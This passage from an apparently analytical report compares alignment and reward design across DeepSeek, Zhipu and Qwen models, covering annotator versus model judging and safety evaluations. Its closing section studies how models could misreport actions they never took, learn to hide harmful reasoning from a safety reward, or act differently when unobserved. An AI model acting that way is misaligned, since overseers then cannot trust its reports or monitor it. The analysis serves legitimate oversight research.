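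DeepSeek instead used its own comparisons for V4. On everyday Chinese writing tasks, V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.7% to 34.1%, mainly because Gemini sometimes kept to its usual style when the user had asked for something else. On the hardest writing prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 beat V4-Pro 52.0% to 45.9%. Annotators also compared V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese office tasks, without knowing which model had produced which result. They judged whether each result completed the task, followed instructions, was accurate and professional, and was well formatted. V4-Pro won or tied 63% of the time, which is only about 19 tasks.

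Zhipu made a similar change when it had a person score GLM-4.5's answers to real user prompts. Both companies now want to know whether customers will like the work, and they test safety separately or don't report it.

### One definition or several?

The three developers arguably define alignment the same way, as giving answers that users prefer and that follow their instructions, with safety as one criterion among several. Their lists of desirable qualities overlap heavily, and all three use rules where an answer can be checked and learned judgement where it can't. Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 both have a late training stage called General RL, and both combine rules, language-model judges and a reward model trained on human preferences. The most recent reports look even more alike, since safety is missing both from GLM-5's three aims for general answers and from the four qualities that V4's annotators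 rated.

The main evidence that the three developers differ in substance is DeepSeek's R1. Its absolute safety labels, separate safety reward and inspection of the reasoning have no counterpart in Zhipu's published training. But Qwen2.5 used one reward model for all six of its criteria, much as Zhipu used one for helpfulness and safety. The contrast is therefore between one DeepSeek model and the other two developers, and it may have ended with DeepSeek's V4.

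Safety results don't closely follow reward design either. R1 gave more unsafe answers than Qwen2.5 in DeepSeek's own test. In the K2-Horizon team's more recent comparison, GLM-5.2 refused more malicious requests than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward, but together they make it hard to argue that Zhipu's single label left its models less safe than DeepSeek's.

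A more lasting difference is who judges which answer is better. Zhipu's annotators did this for ChatGLM, DeepSeek-V3 did it for R1, and V4 largely judges its own answers. Two companies can use the same criteria and still reward different answers, because a person and a language model won't apply a word like "helpful" in the same way. Zhipu is more conservative here than DeepSeek. It still trained a reward model on human choices for GLM-4.5, and it added answers written by human experts for GLM-5.

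These documents are not enough to compare how much weight each company gives to safety, because each company discloses different details, and one that writes more about safety may only be more open about it. Zhipu published the number of human comparisons and the accuracy of ChatGLM's reward model, but only a few sentences of its guidelines. DeepSeek published R1's full judging instructions and its filter's standards, but not the guidelines behind the 106,000 safety labels. Qwen defined its six criteria clearly but did not give the number of preference pairs.

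Differences between ChatGLM and R1 could also reflect how the whole field changed over time, since ChatGLM's RLHF experiments used models from around October 2023, more than a year before R1. GLM-4.5 is a fairer match for R1 and Qwen3 because all three are from 2025, but Zhipu was disclosing much less about its reward model by then.

### Honesty and unobserved behaviour

All three developers want accurate answers, but a model can be inaccurate without being dishonest, for example when it repeats an error from its training data. Claiming to have run a test that it never ran is dishonest. Qwen's truthfulness criterion covers claims that the context doesn't support, and Zhipu's annotators considered factual correctness. But a labeller who sees only the final text often can't tell whether the model did what it describes.

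The most relevant published rule, one of eleven standards in DeepSeek's filter, forbids the assistant to invent services or actions it can't perform, such as promising to send an email, transfer files or report something to the authorities. This rule suits a chatbot without tools, but an agent can send emails, so a reviewer would have to check its claims against a record of its actions. The filter would also miss most false claims of this kind, because it reviews a conversation only if the user's message contains a listed keyword.

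Unusually, R1's safety reward covers the model's reasoning, where signs of deception might appear. But it targets harmful content, and it could teach the model to stop writing such content down without changing what leads to it. DeepSeek also edited the style of the reasoning to suit users. Annotators rewrote early examples to sound more natural and conversational, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and R1 learned to reason in the first person. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that it reflects DeepSeek's engineering rather than human-like intelligence. R1's reasoning is therefore a less reliable guide to its intentions than its frank tone suggests.

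None of the labelling criteria, rewards or preference tests described here covers whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved. Comparing two answers to the same prompt can't show this, because the model gave both in the same situation. To find out, a developer would have to give the model the same task with and without signs of monitoring and compare its behavior.
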